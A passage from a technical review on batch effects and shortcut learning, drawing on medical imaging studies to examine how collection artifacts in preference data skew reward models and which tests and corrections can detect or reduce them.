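To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The third column of the table, calculated from the disease rates, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

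| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | New X-rays, same hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

In the dataset with balanced disease rates, the images still showed which hospital they came from, but this didn't help with the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the hospitals it was trained on. As the disease rates at the training hospitals moved further apart, the network scored better on those hospitals and the gap between those scores and its Indiana scores widened. It may also have got worse in Indiana, but that is less certain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

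A network can recognise the site an image came from without using it for the diagnosis. Training encourages it to use the site only when the site helps predict the label.

Batch effects also appeared within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time, partly because the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and one stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatient X-rays and 32.8% for emergency ones. The labels had a batch effect too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

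Preference data has no exact counterpart to a hospital with a higher rate of pneumonia, because the two answers in a pair normally come from the same batch, and whatever they share cancels out of the difference between their reward scores.

### When all the positive cases come from one source

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays, with all the positive cases from one source and all the negative cases from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a similar dataset, in which disease and source were completely confounded. Its 408 positive images came from publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from NIH.

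DeGrave and colleagues report that their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources as its training data and 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They had expected a dataset drawn entirely from that region to work better, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections. When they trained a network on that dataset and tested it on the first one, its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

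To test whether the images from publications had shown more obvious cases, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler networks did no better.

Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network often highlighted the letters marking a patient's left or right side. These markers looked different in each source. A heat map alone doesn't prove that the network relies on a marker, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability that the image was positive rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, and fell only to about 99% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times rarely changed the output as much. This example involves only two images, but the marker must have caused the change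 because everything else stayed the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same approach when they rewrote answers to change one feature at a time.

Testing on a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, even at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can predict the disease better in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease explained only a minority of their network's performance. OpenAI's test on a held-out group of InstructGPT annotators had the same weakness, since all the groups came from one team.

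Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of the whole image can also be shortcuts, so cropping out the markers would not solve the problem.

The preference pairs that Wang and colleagues built had the same structure as these COVID-19 images, because GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer.

### Splitting tumour slides by hospital

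Before pathologists examine tumour tissue under a microscope, laboratories fix it, cut it into thin slices and stain it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Neural networks identified the hospital each slide came from with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer.

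Researchers often adjust slides to a common colour scheme to remove such differences. The average AUC stayed above 0.850 for all six cancers with every adjustment that Howard and colleagues tried, including two kinds of greyscale. The slides also differed in texture, which the colour adjustments barely changed.

To see how much this mattered, they trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, and split the data in two ways. A random split puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test set. The other split keeps each hospital's slides together, so the network is never tested on a hospital it trained on. An optimisation method assigns hospitals to groups so that the characteristic being predicted is about equally common in each group.

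| Characteristic | AUC, random split | AUC, split by hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Stage, one type of lung cancer | 0.599 | 0.521 |
| Mucus-producing type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The average AUC fell by 0.069. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict with a random split, 20 (36%) were no longer detectable. Colour adjustment reduced that share to between 18% and 27%.

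Predictions of tumour grade and most tumour subtypes, which pathologists can identify by eye, were hardly affected. The slides came from the same hospitals, so the site was just as recognisable, but these predictions evidently depended little on it. Ancestry varied greatly between hospitals and affects tissue less obviously, and predictions of it in breast cancer fell to chance.

A drop doesn't prove that a network used the site. Howard and colleagues point out that some mutations were rare, so their results could change by chance, and that splitting by hospital can also hide a real association present at only one site. They had some further evidence that networks used the site to predict ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with mostly African-American patients, and with a random split, networks more often misclassified its patients of European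 ancestry as African-American. But this check included only three such patients.

### Foundation models that still encode the hospital

Many current systems start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images without diagnosis labels. The model turns a small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers train a simple classifier on those numbers. Reward models similarly start from a language model.

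de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier could recover the centre from the numbers with accuracies of about 93 to 99%. For one model, Phikon-v2, it was right about the centre 99.3% of the time and about the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

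Their robustness index looks at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar numbers:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1. Random numbers would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type exactly as often as they share a centre (21% of the time). A model that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, since a quarter of its neighbours would still come from the same centre.

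To find out whether the centre information encoded in the numbers affected diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues studied the mistakes of a classifier that labels each patch with the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They looked at breast and bowel cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. These neighbours determined the wrong answer, so this is direct evidence that the centre influenced it.

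Logistic regression can learn to ignore the numbers that mainly encode the centre, but it still tended to get the same patches wrong. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly remove information about the centre afterwards, because patients differ between centres and the numbers that encode the centre probably also carry medical information.

Kömen and colleagues (2026) extended this work in PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, classifiers could identify the hospital from the output of 20 models with 88 to 98% accuracy. PathoROB's version of the index counts only neighbours that match in class but not hospital, or in hospital but not class. The score is the share that match in class, so 1 would be ideal. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB scores ranged from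 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust.

PathoROB also tests how easily a classifier learns to use the hospital as a shortcut. Researchers train simple classifiers on the numbers a model produces for each image, strengthen the link between class and hospital in the training data, and measure how much performance falls. *croma*, a software package for such tests, measures the fall relative to how far the classifier had been above chance, so that a weak model doesn't look robust only because it had little performance to lose. BIFOLD describes one case in which a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

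A model can perform well on diagnosis and still retain information about which hospital an image came from. In *Biased data, biased AI*, a network was trained only to classify cancers, but its outputs could be used to identify the hospital with more than 86% accuracy. The figure was 70% for an earlier network with the same design, trained on non-medical images.

### Correcting the measurements

Brain researchers often reduce a scan to a table of measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex in different regions. They can then apply ComBat to the table, with scanners as batches and regions in place of genes. *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (Fortin et al., 2018) did this with data from 11 scanners. ComBat reduced the differences between scanners and made later statistical analyses more powerful and reproducible.

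However, ComBat only adjusts the average and spread of each measurement. If two regions vary together on one scanner but not on another, a neural network could still use that pattern to identify the scanner. When sites scan different kinds of people, ComBat can account only for the differences that researchers have recorded, such as age.

Yamashita and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, therefore sent the same nine healthy people to 12 sites. They separated the difference between sites into two parts:

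$$\text{site difference} = \text{measurement bias} + \text{sampling bias}$$

Measurement bias comes from the scanner and the way staff use it, and sampling bias comes from the people each site recruits. Travelling subjects, who are scanned at more than one site, serve the same purpose as the Quartet project's reference cells. A consistent difference between one person's scans at two sites is measurement bias. Subtracting it from the difference between the sites' ordinary participants leaves the sampling bias. Both biases were at least as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

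Correcting only for measurement bias reduced that bias by 29% and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%, while preserving real differences between the participants. In the café example, the chain would correct for the hot plate but keep the commuters' preference for dark roast. Most of the bias remained, and scans of nine healthy people can't show whether a scanner affects patients' scans differently.

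### Training a network to forget the scanner

When a network works on the images themselves, there is no table to correct. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, instead changed how the network learns. One part of it turns a brain scan into features, a second predicts something useful from them, such as the person's age, and a third tries to identify the scanner. Training alternates between three steps. It first improves the useful prediction, then the scanner classifier, and finally changes the features so that the scanner classifier can no longer tell the scanners apart. The last step minimises

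$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conf}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n$$

where $N$ is the number of scanners and $p_n$ is the probability that the classifier gives to scanner $n$. With two scanners, the loss is 2.31 if the classifier is 99% sure and falls to its minimum of 0.69 if it gives each scanner 50%.

In the experiments, the scanner classifier's accuracy fell to about chance while the network still predicted age well. The features could still contain scanner information that a different classifier might detect. A fair check is to train a new classifier on the finished features.

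Training a network to forget the scanner also does harm when scanner and diagnosis are linked. If all the older people were scanned on one machine, any feature that reveals age also helps to reveal the scanner, and the third step would push the network to discard it. For datasets with different age ranges, Dinsdale and colleagues therefore applied this step only to people of ages that both datasets covered. When confounding is complete, there is no such overlap. DeGrave and colleagues say this is why a popular group of methods that train a network to ignore an image's source could not have fixed the COVID-19 detectors.

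### Does any of this beat ordinary training?

Two benchmarks raised doubts about methods designed to work across sites. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a task called Camelyon17, in which a network has to recognise tumours in tissue from five hospitals. Researchers train the network on three hospitals, use a fourth to choose the best version, and test that version on the fifth.

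| Training method | Aim | Accuracy at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lowest average error | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | Lowest error at the worst hospital | 68.4% |
| IRM | Features for which one classifier is best at every hospital | 64.2% |
| CORAL | Features with similar statistics at every hospital | 59.5% |

Ordinary training reached 93.2% accuracy on new images from the three training hospitals, so the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital was large, and none of the special methods reduced it. Repeated runs of the same method typically differed by six to eight points, so the methods' order in the table is uncertain.

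Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found much the same in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the benchmark DomainBed. Across seven collections of non-medical images, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had often reported larger gains, but they chose settings in different ways and compared their methods with weaker versions of ordinary training. Choosing settings is difficult because a developer has no labelled data from the site where the system will be used.

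More recent results on foundation models are better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training that raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved results on other benchmarks. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and tended towards 0.9. On one of PathoROB's datasets, however, neighbours became slightly less likely to share a class.

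These studies trained models to ignore known causes of variation, the stain and the scanner, while the methods in *WILDS* tried to remove every difference between hospitals. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) uses a version of the travelling subjects, training for consistent predictions when different scanners digitise the same slide. Because the tissue is identical, the network can learn to ignore differences between the images without losing information about the patient.

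## Which tests reveal batch effects in preference data?

Tests that compare what people rewarded in each batch, or what reward models trained on each batch have learned, are more useful than checking whether one can tell which batch a sample came from. Analysts in genomics and hospital imaging often start with that check. Batches of preference data can usually be told apart, but they can differ in many ways that don't affect what a reward model learns.

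Every test needs a baseline, which a developer can get by randomly dividing the annotators of a single batch into two fake batches and running the test on those. Any difference between the fake batches must come from chance or from individual annotators, so a difference between real batches suggests a batch effect only if it is clearly larger.

### Predicting the batch

Torralba and Efros introduced this kind of test in 2011 with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 image collections a picture came from, and it did much better than chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with modern neural networks and three large collections of web images. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When Liu and He split one collection into several fake collections, the network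 could only memorise individual images, and with enough images it could not do even that.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that such results overstate how much the content differs. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them leaves faint traces that a network can recognise. They point out that a tiny network reached 72.4% on a task where human experts reached 45.4%. When they grouped the images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. A successful classifier may therefore have found something trivial, although the grouping result doesn't prove that the contents are alike, since a few large groups can reflect only the most prominent differences.

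A developer can train such classifiers on the prompts, on single answers or on the differences between the two answers in a pair. If a classifier can identify the batch from the prompts, the batches may only differ in topic, such as programming and cooking. That is expected and harmless in itself, because both answers share the prompt. It becomes a problem if raters also favored different things in each batch, as in the earlier scroll bar example.

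A single answer is usually enough to identify the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots answer the same prompts, and their classifier identified which one wrote an answer 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. With four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the answers had to be short, and to 91.4% when they had to be plain text. But the classifier could barely distinguish two sampling settings of the same model (59.6% at best, where guessing would give 50%). It would therefore readily detect answers from a new model in a batch, but could miss a change in sampling settings.

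A classifier trained to predict which batch a comparison came from, using the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's, can succeed either because the answers themselves differed across batches or because people chose differently. To separate these explanations, a developer can train two classifiers to predict the batch from the prompt and both answers, in random order, and give only one of them the preference label. If the label improves the predictions, people in different batches chose differently between similar pairs.

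In the earlier length example, batch B supplied 3,000 of the 4,000 pairs, so without the label every pair has a 75% chance of coming from B. If the longer answer won, the chance rises to 84% (2,100 of 2,500 pairs), and if the shorter one won, it falls to 60% (900 of 1,500). B is the best guess either way, so accuracy stays at 75% and there seems to be no batch effect. But the classifier's average loss falls from 0.562 to 0.527 with the label, so developers should compare losses rather than accuracies.

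Principal component plots and neighbourhood tests such as kBET can also be applied to embeddings, but they are poorly suited to preference data. They would flag almost any two batches with different prompts or answer-writing models, and they don't use the preference labels.

### Predicting the label from style

A classifier can also look for artifacts within a single batch by predicting the preferred answer from style alone. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied synthetic pairs in which a larger model always wrote the preferred answer and a smaller one the rejected answer. If a share $p_c$ of preferred answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected answers have some feature, a classifier that uses only this feature has an accuracy of

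$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

In the earlier example, the phrase "I hope this helps" appeared in 30% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so predictions based on that phrase alone would be 60% accurate. Real models differ in many features at once. On answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, had an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

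Curci and colleagues also show that developers need to run this test separately for each type of prompt. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. If both subjects are equally common, headings don't predict which answer is preferred overall, but within each subject they predict it 80% of the time.

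Nobody had judged the answers in these pairs, so the link between style and label came from the choice of models. The same result would be ambiguous in human data, because people may prefer answers with headings.

### Letting preferences vary by batch

The most direct test for existing data extends the regression that Movva and colleagues used for single datasets. Each feature of the answers gets an average weight plus a correction for each batch:

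$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_b + \sum_j (\beta_j + \delta_{jb})\, z_j\Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in answer A minus the amount in answer B, $\beta_j$ is the feature's average weight, and $\delta_{jb}$ is the difference between batch $b$'s weight and that average. If A is always the answer on the left, $\alpha_b$ measures the preference for the left answer in batch $b$. A batch-specific preference appears as a $\delta_{jb}$ clearly different from zero. The features must mean the same thing in every batch, so a developer should define them once for the pooled data.

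A difference in weights can also come from the prompts. In this invented example, every pair contrasts an answer with a list and one without:

| Share won by the list | How-to questions | Personal questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 70% of 800 pairs | 40% of 200 pairs | 64% |
| Batch B | 70% of 200 pairs | 40% of 800 pairs | 46% |

With one weight per batch, the regression estimates a weight for lists of 0.58 in batch A and −0.16 in batch B. The gap of 0.74 is eight times its standard error, even though people in both batches judged lists the same way. Letting the weight also vary by type of question reduces the difference between batches to zero. If A had contained only how-to questions and B only personal ones, the regression couldn't have separated the effect of batch from the effect of question type. Variance partition has the same limit when applied to gene data.

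Carelessness shrinks all of a batch's weights, so a developer should look for a weight that changes sign or changes much more than the others. Some differences will also appear by chance. With 20 features in 10 batches there are 200 corrections, and about 10 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the batches were identical. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, as ComBat does, reduces this problem.

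Movva and colleagues similarly fitted separate weights for each annotator in Community Alignment. Even with only a few examples per person, this improved predictions of that person's other choices. Together with the opposite preferences they found across datasets, this is good evidence that weights vary in real preference data and that a regression can detect the variation. The method described above for separating batches from prompts still rests on reasoning alone.

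### Comparing groups on the same pairs

Psychometrics, the study of tests and questionnaires, has a related method called differential item functioning. Suppose two groups of pupils do equally well on a mathematics test overall, but one group does much worse on a question about cricket scores. The question probably measures familiarity with cricket as well as mathematics. For one question, the usual model is

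$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a + b\,\theta + c\,g)$$

where $\theta$ is the pupil's ability, estimated from the whole test, and $g$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If $c$ isn't zero, pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly.

Applied to preference data, the method treats each pair as a question and each batch as a group. Because everyone judges the same pairs, differences between groups can't come from different prompts or answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it for finding annotators who interpret "helpful" differently. For example, one group might favour supportive answers over informative ones but agree with the other group on everything else.

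The method should transfer well, but it needs pairs labelled in several batches, and most datasets have few or none. If ten people per batch label a pair and opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the difference between two batches is about 22 percentage points, so developers would have to combine many pairs that differ in the same feature.

Annotators also have no single ability to match on. A developer could match on a general tendency, such as how much each person likes long answers, but would then miss the effect of an interface that makes everyone in a batch dislike long answers. Comparing the raw choices works better for that kind of artifact. With either method, a difference could reflect different values or a different reading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators to find out how they interpret the criteria.

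### Training on one batch and testing on another

In a held-out-batch test, developers train a reward model on all batches but one and test it on the one left out. OpenAI's test with five groups of annotators worked this way. Training a separate reward model on each batch takes more work but gives a grid that is easier to interpret. The figures in this one are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
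|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 74% | 62% | 44% |
| Batch B | 72% | 62% | 45% |
| Batch C | 43% | 47% | 73% |

Batch B is merely harder to predict. Even the reward model trained on B gets only 62% there, and the one trained on A does just as well, so B probably has noisier labels or closer choices. In batch C, by contrast, its own reward model predicts the labels well while the others do worse than guessing. Noisy labels and close choices only pull accuracy towards 50%, so accuracy clearly below that means the batches' labels reflect opposite preferences. The right comparison is therefore down a column, between a batch's own reward model and the others.

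*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. The cause was a conflict between two labelling standards, not a collection artifact, so even accuracy below 50% doesn't show why batches disagree.

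Most gaps are smaller. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others, using three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. The paper mainly studies training on labels from a weaker model, but its figures imply that even with the original labels, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by about 5.2 points on average. Prompts, answers, annotators and standards all differed between datasets, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

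A gap can also mean that a batch contains too few relevant comparisons, in which case a reward model can fail without having learned anything false. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had learned reasonably large margins but did worse than the one trained on Reddit votes. Their training pairs were less well connected to the test answers, meaning roughly that fewer of them compared the kinds of answers in the test.

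The grid is fair only if all the reward models start from the same base model, train on the same number of pairs, and are tested on pairs whose annotators and prompts appear in none of the training sets. It also helps to record average margins, because accuracy can stay high even when a large share of the labels are wrong.

Such a grid could help explain why reward models did badly on people with at most a secondary education in the second recruitment wave of Community Alignment. This group supplied about 30,000 of the pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues used, enough to train a separate reward model. If that model also did badly on other members of the group, their choices would be harder to predict. If it did much better on them than a reward model trained on equally many pairs from the first wave, this group and the first wave would favor different things.

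Evidence from hospital imaging strongly supports held-out tests, and experiments show that they also work well on preference data. However, they miss artifacts that all batches share.

### What new prompts can show

New prompts can also reveal whether a reward model's performance depends on familiar data. About 70% of the prompts in the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) were unreleased questions from real users. Leading reward models scored roughly 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

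Much of that drop may come from the format. The old benchmark has two answers per prompt, while the new one usually has one correct answer and three wrong ones. A reward model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three about 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3$), a 17-point drop even with the same prompts. Malik and colleagues also chose harder subjects. Measuring the effect of unfamiliar prompts would require comparing old and new prompts of the same difficulty in the same format.

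Another of their results suggests that accuracy tests can miss a mismatch between batches. A reward model trained only on the Skywork data had a good benchmark score. But when they used it for reinforcement learning with prompts from the Tulu 3 mixture, the chatbot did significantly worse than with reward models trained on matching prompts.

### Pairs that should make no difference

For annotators, the simplest negative control is a pair of identical answers, neither of which should win more often. If annotators are forced to choose and pick the left-hand answer 60% of the time, the layout or their habits must be responsible. With 400 such choices per batch, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the test can detect a bias of about 5 points. Identical answers can't be used to test a reward model, because it gives the same text the same score.

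For ordinary pairs, developers can show the answers in both orders. If 70% of people choose an answer when it is on the left and 55% choose it when it is on the right, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.52, is the preference for the answer itself, and half their difference, 0.32, is the preference for the left side.

Developers can test both people and reward models for batch effects using trivial rewordings, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A single reward model's preference between the two could come from its base model. But if a developer trains a reward model on each batch from the same base, and repeats each training run to measure chance variation, a consistent difference in preference between batches must come from the data.

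Malik and colleagues included a similar test in their benchmark, with 102 questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model behind *Rufus-Air*, got 72.9 on these questions but 96.4 on recognising answers that stay on topic.

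Negative controls should transfer well from genetics to preference data because developers can write as many as they need, whereas geneticists have to find genes that aren't affected by the factor they are studying. This is an inference, since the benchmark compares finished reward models rather than batches. Controls also reveal only the biases they are designed to detect, so a pair of equally long answers can't show that an interface penalises length.

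### Rewriting answers twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice when they changed one feature at a time. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, show why one rewrite isn't enough, which is that the language model often changes other things too. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, a language model first writes a version $y'$ without it, then rewrites $y'$ into a version $y''$ that has it again. The estimated effect is the average of

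$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

For answers that originally lack the feature, the two rewrites swap places in the formula. The language model has rewritten both versions, so any changes it makes to every text cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested single and double rewrites on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved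 further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

On real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that some of the reported bias towards length may come from how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

The cancellation works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. Changes to length could easily violate the first assumption, because a language model may add facts when it expands an answer and delete them when it shortens one.

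RATE alone shows what a reward model rewards, but not which data it learned this from. To test for a batch effect, a developer could train one reward model per batch from the same base model and score the same rewritten answers with each. Noisy labels shrink all of a model's scores, so the results need a common scale, which the developer could get by dividing each model's scores by their typical spread. Experiments on reward models support the rewriting method well, but this extension to batches is based on reasoning, not experiments. People would still have to judge the rewritten pairs to show whether they want what the model rewards.

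### What each test needs and misses

| Test | Data needed | Detects | Misses | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch classifier on prompts or answers | Batch labels | Recognisable prompts or answer-writing models | Whether preferences differ | Partly; experiments on images and chatbot answers |
| Batch classifier with and without the preference label | Batch and preference labels | Different choices between similar pairs | Why the choices differ | Well; reasoning |
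| Neighbourhood mixing, principal components | Embeddings and batch labels | Large differences in content or style | Whether preferences differ | Badly; reasoning |
| Predicting the label from style | Chosen and rejected answers | Style that accompanies winning | Whether people like the style | Well; experiments on synthetic preference pairs |
| Weights that vary by batch | Batch labels and shared features | Batch-specific preferences | Unlisted features; complete confounding | Well; experiments on preference data, reasoning for separating batch from prompt |
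| Differential item functioning | The same pairs labelled in several batches | Pairs that groups judge differently | A bias that affects all pairs alike | Well; reasoning |
| Held-out-batch grid | Enough pairs per batch to train on | Preferences that don't carry over or are reversed | Artifacts common to all batches; the cause of a gap | Well; experiments on preference data |
| Negative controls | New labels on special pairs, in both orders | Effects of position or wording | Anything the controls don't vary | Well; reasoning |
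| RATE | One reward model per batch and a language model for rewriting | Features that each reward model rewards | Whether people want them rewarded | Well; experiments on reward models, reasoning for batches |

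## Which corrections work after the data have been collected?

A developer who has pooled preference data from several batches usually can't collect it again. Geneticists with the same problem often use ComBat, which removes differences between batch averages. ComBat works poorly on preference data because those averages either cancel out or contain the preference the reward model is supposed to learn.

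### Why ComBat fails on preference pairs

A reward model turns an answer into an embedding $h$, and its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$. Suppose a developer subtracts the batch's average embedding $m_b$ from every answer in batch $b$. The margin is then

$$w\cdot(h_c - m_b) - w\cdot(h_r - m_b) = w\cdot(h_c - h_r)$$

The correction cancels, just as the severity of an annotator who judges both answers does.

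The developer could instead correct the differences between chosen and rejected answers. In an invented example, chosen answers are 40 words longer than rejected ones on average in batch A and 10 words shorter in batch B. The batches are equally large, so the overall average is 15 words longer. To move both batches to that average, the developer subtracts 25 words from every difference in A and adds 25 to every difference in B. This reverses the length preference in a typical pair from B, because someone preferred an answer that was 10 words shorter and the pair now counts as a preference for one that is 15 words longer.

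Centring every batch on zero is worse still. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first training step moves the weights in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If that average is zero for every feature, the weights don't move. With fixed embeddings and a linear last layer, the loss is then lowest when all weights are zero, so every answer gets the same score.

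Geneticists keep the batch-correction method ComBat from removing the effect of an illness by including each patient's diagnosis as a covariate. The equivalent for preference data would be to put the two answers in random order and include which one won as a covariate. But in random order, the average feature difference between the first and second answers is close to zero in every batch, so ComBat has almost nothing to remove. A batch-specific preference changes how a feature relates to the label, and ComBat has no term for that.

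Protecting a variable in this way is risky even in genomics. *Simulating ComBat* describes simulations with 48 samples and no real group difference. One implementation of ComBat produced about 109,000 false findings when the groups were unevenly spread across the batches, and about 5,600 when samples were assigned to batches at random. The distortion was smallest when the researchers did not give ComBat the group labels.

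ComBat also divides by each batch's spread. Dividing by a positive number can't change which answer a feature favours, so this step can at most correct for unequal noise. But the spread of the embeddings depends on how much the answers differ, not on how carefully people compared them, so it is the wrong measure of that noise. A better approach is to estimate a noise factor for each batch from its labels, as in the earlier model of a careless annotator. This requires some features to vary in several batches. If one batch varies only in correctness and another only in politeness, we can't tell from the labels whether the second batch is noisier or people care less about politeness.

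*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a related method for text, which finds the directions in an embedding that predict where a document came from and deletes them. Summaries of US congressional bills and senators' tweets then group more by subject and less by source. Applied to preference pairs, this method would not correct the problem in the scroll bar example, because both batches contain the same kinds of answers and no direction identifies the source. If one batch has longer answers, length helps identify the source, and deleting it could stop the reward model from using length at all. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) adds that no single measurement can establish that such a deletion worked, since traces of the source may remain in nonlinear form and useful meaning may be lost.

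### Giving the reward model the batch label

A more promising approach is to include the batch in the model. Developers can add the source to the input, give each batch its own scoring layer on top of a shared network, or estimate an adjustment for each annotator. In the length example, a reward model with separate scoring layers would learn −0.41 for batch A and 0.85 for batch B.

The chatbot's users don't belong to either batch of annotators, so the developer has to choose which weight for length to use. Taking the equal average, 0.22, is also a choice. Splitting each score into a shared part and a batch part doesn't avoid the decision, because adding 0.3 to the shared weight for length and subtracting 0.3 from both batch weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the shared weight. The developer needs outside information, for example that annotators in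 batch A disliked scrolling and that users won't have to scroll.

Tests on real collection variables provide some evidence for this approach. Movva and colleagues' annotator weights improved predictions in Community Alignment, but the labelling-standard input that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried did not help under complete confounding. Researchers have mostly tested the other methods on length, formatting and similar features of answers.

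### Training the reward model to ignore the batch

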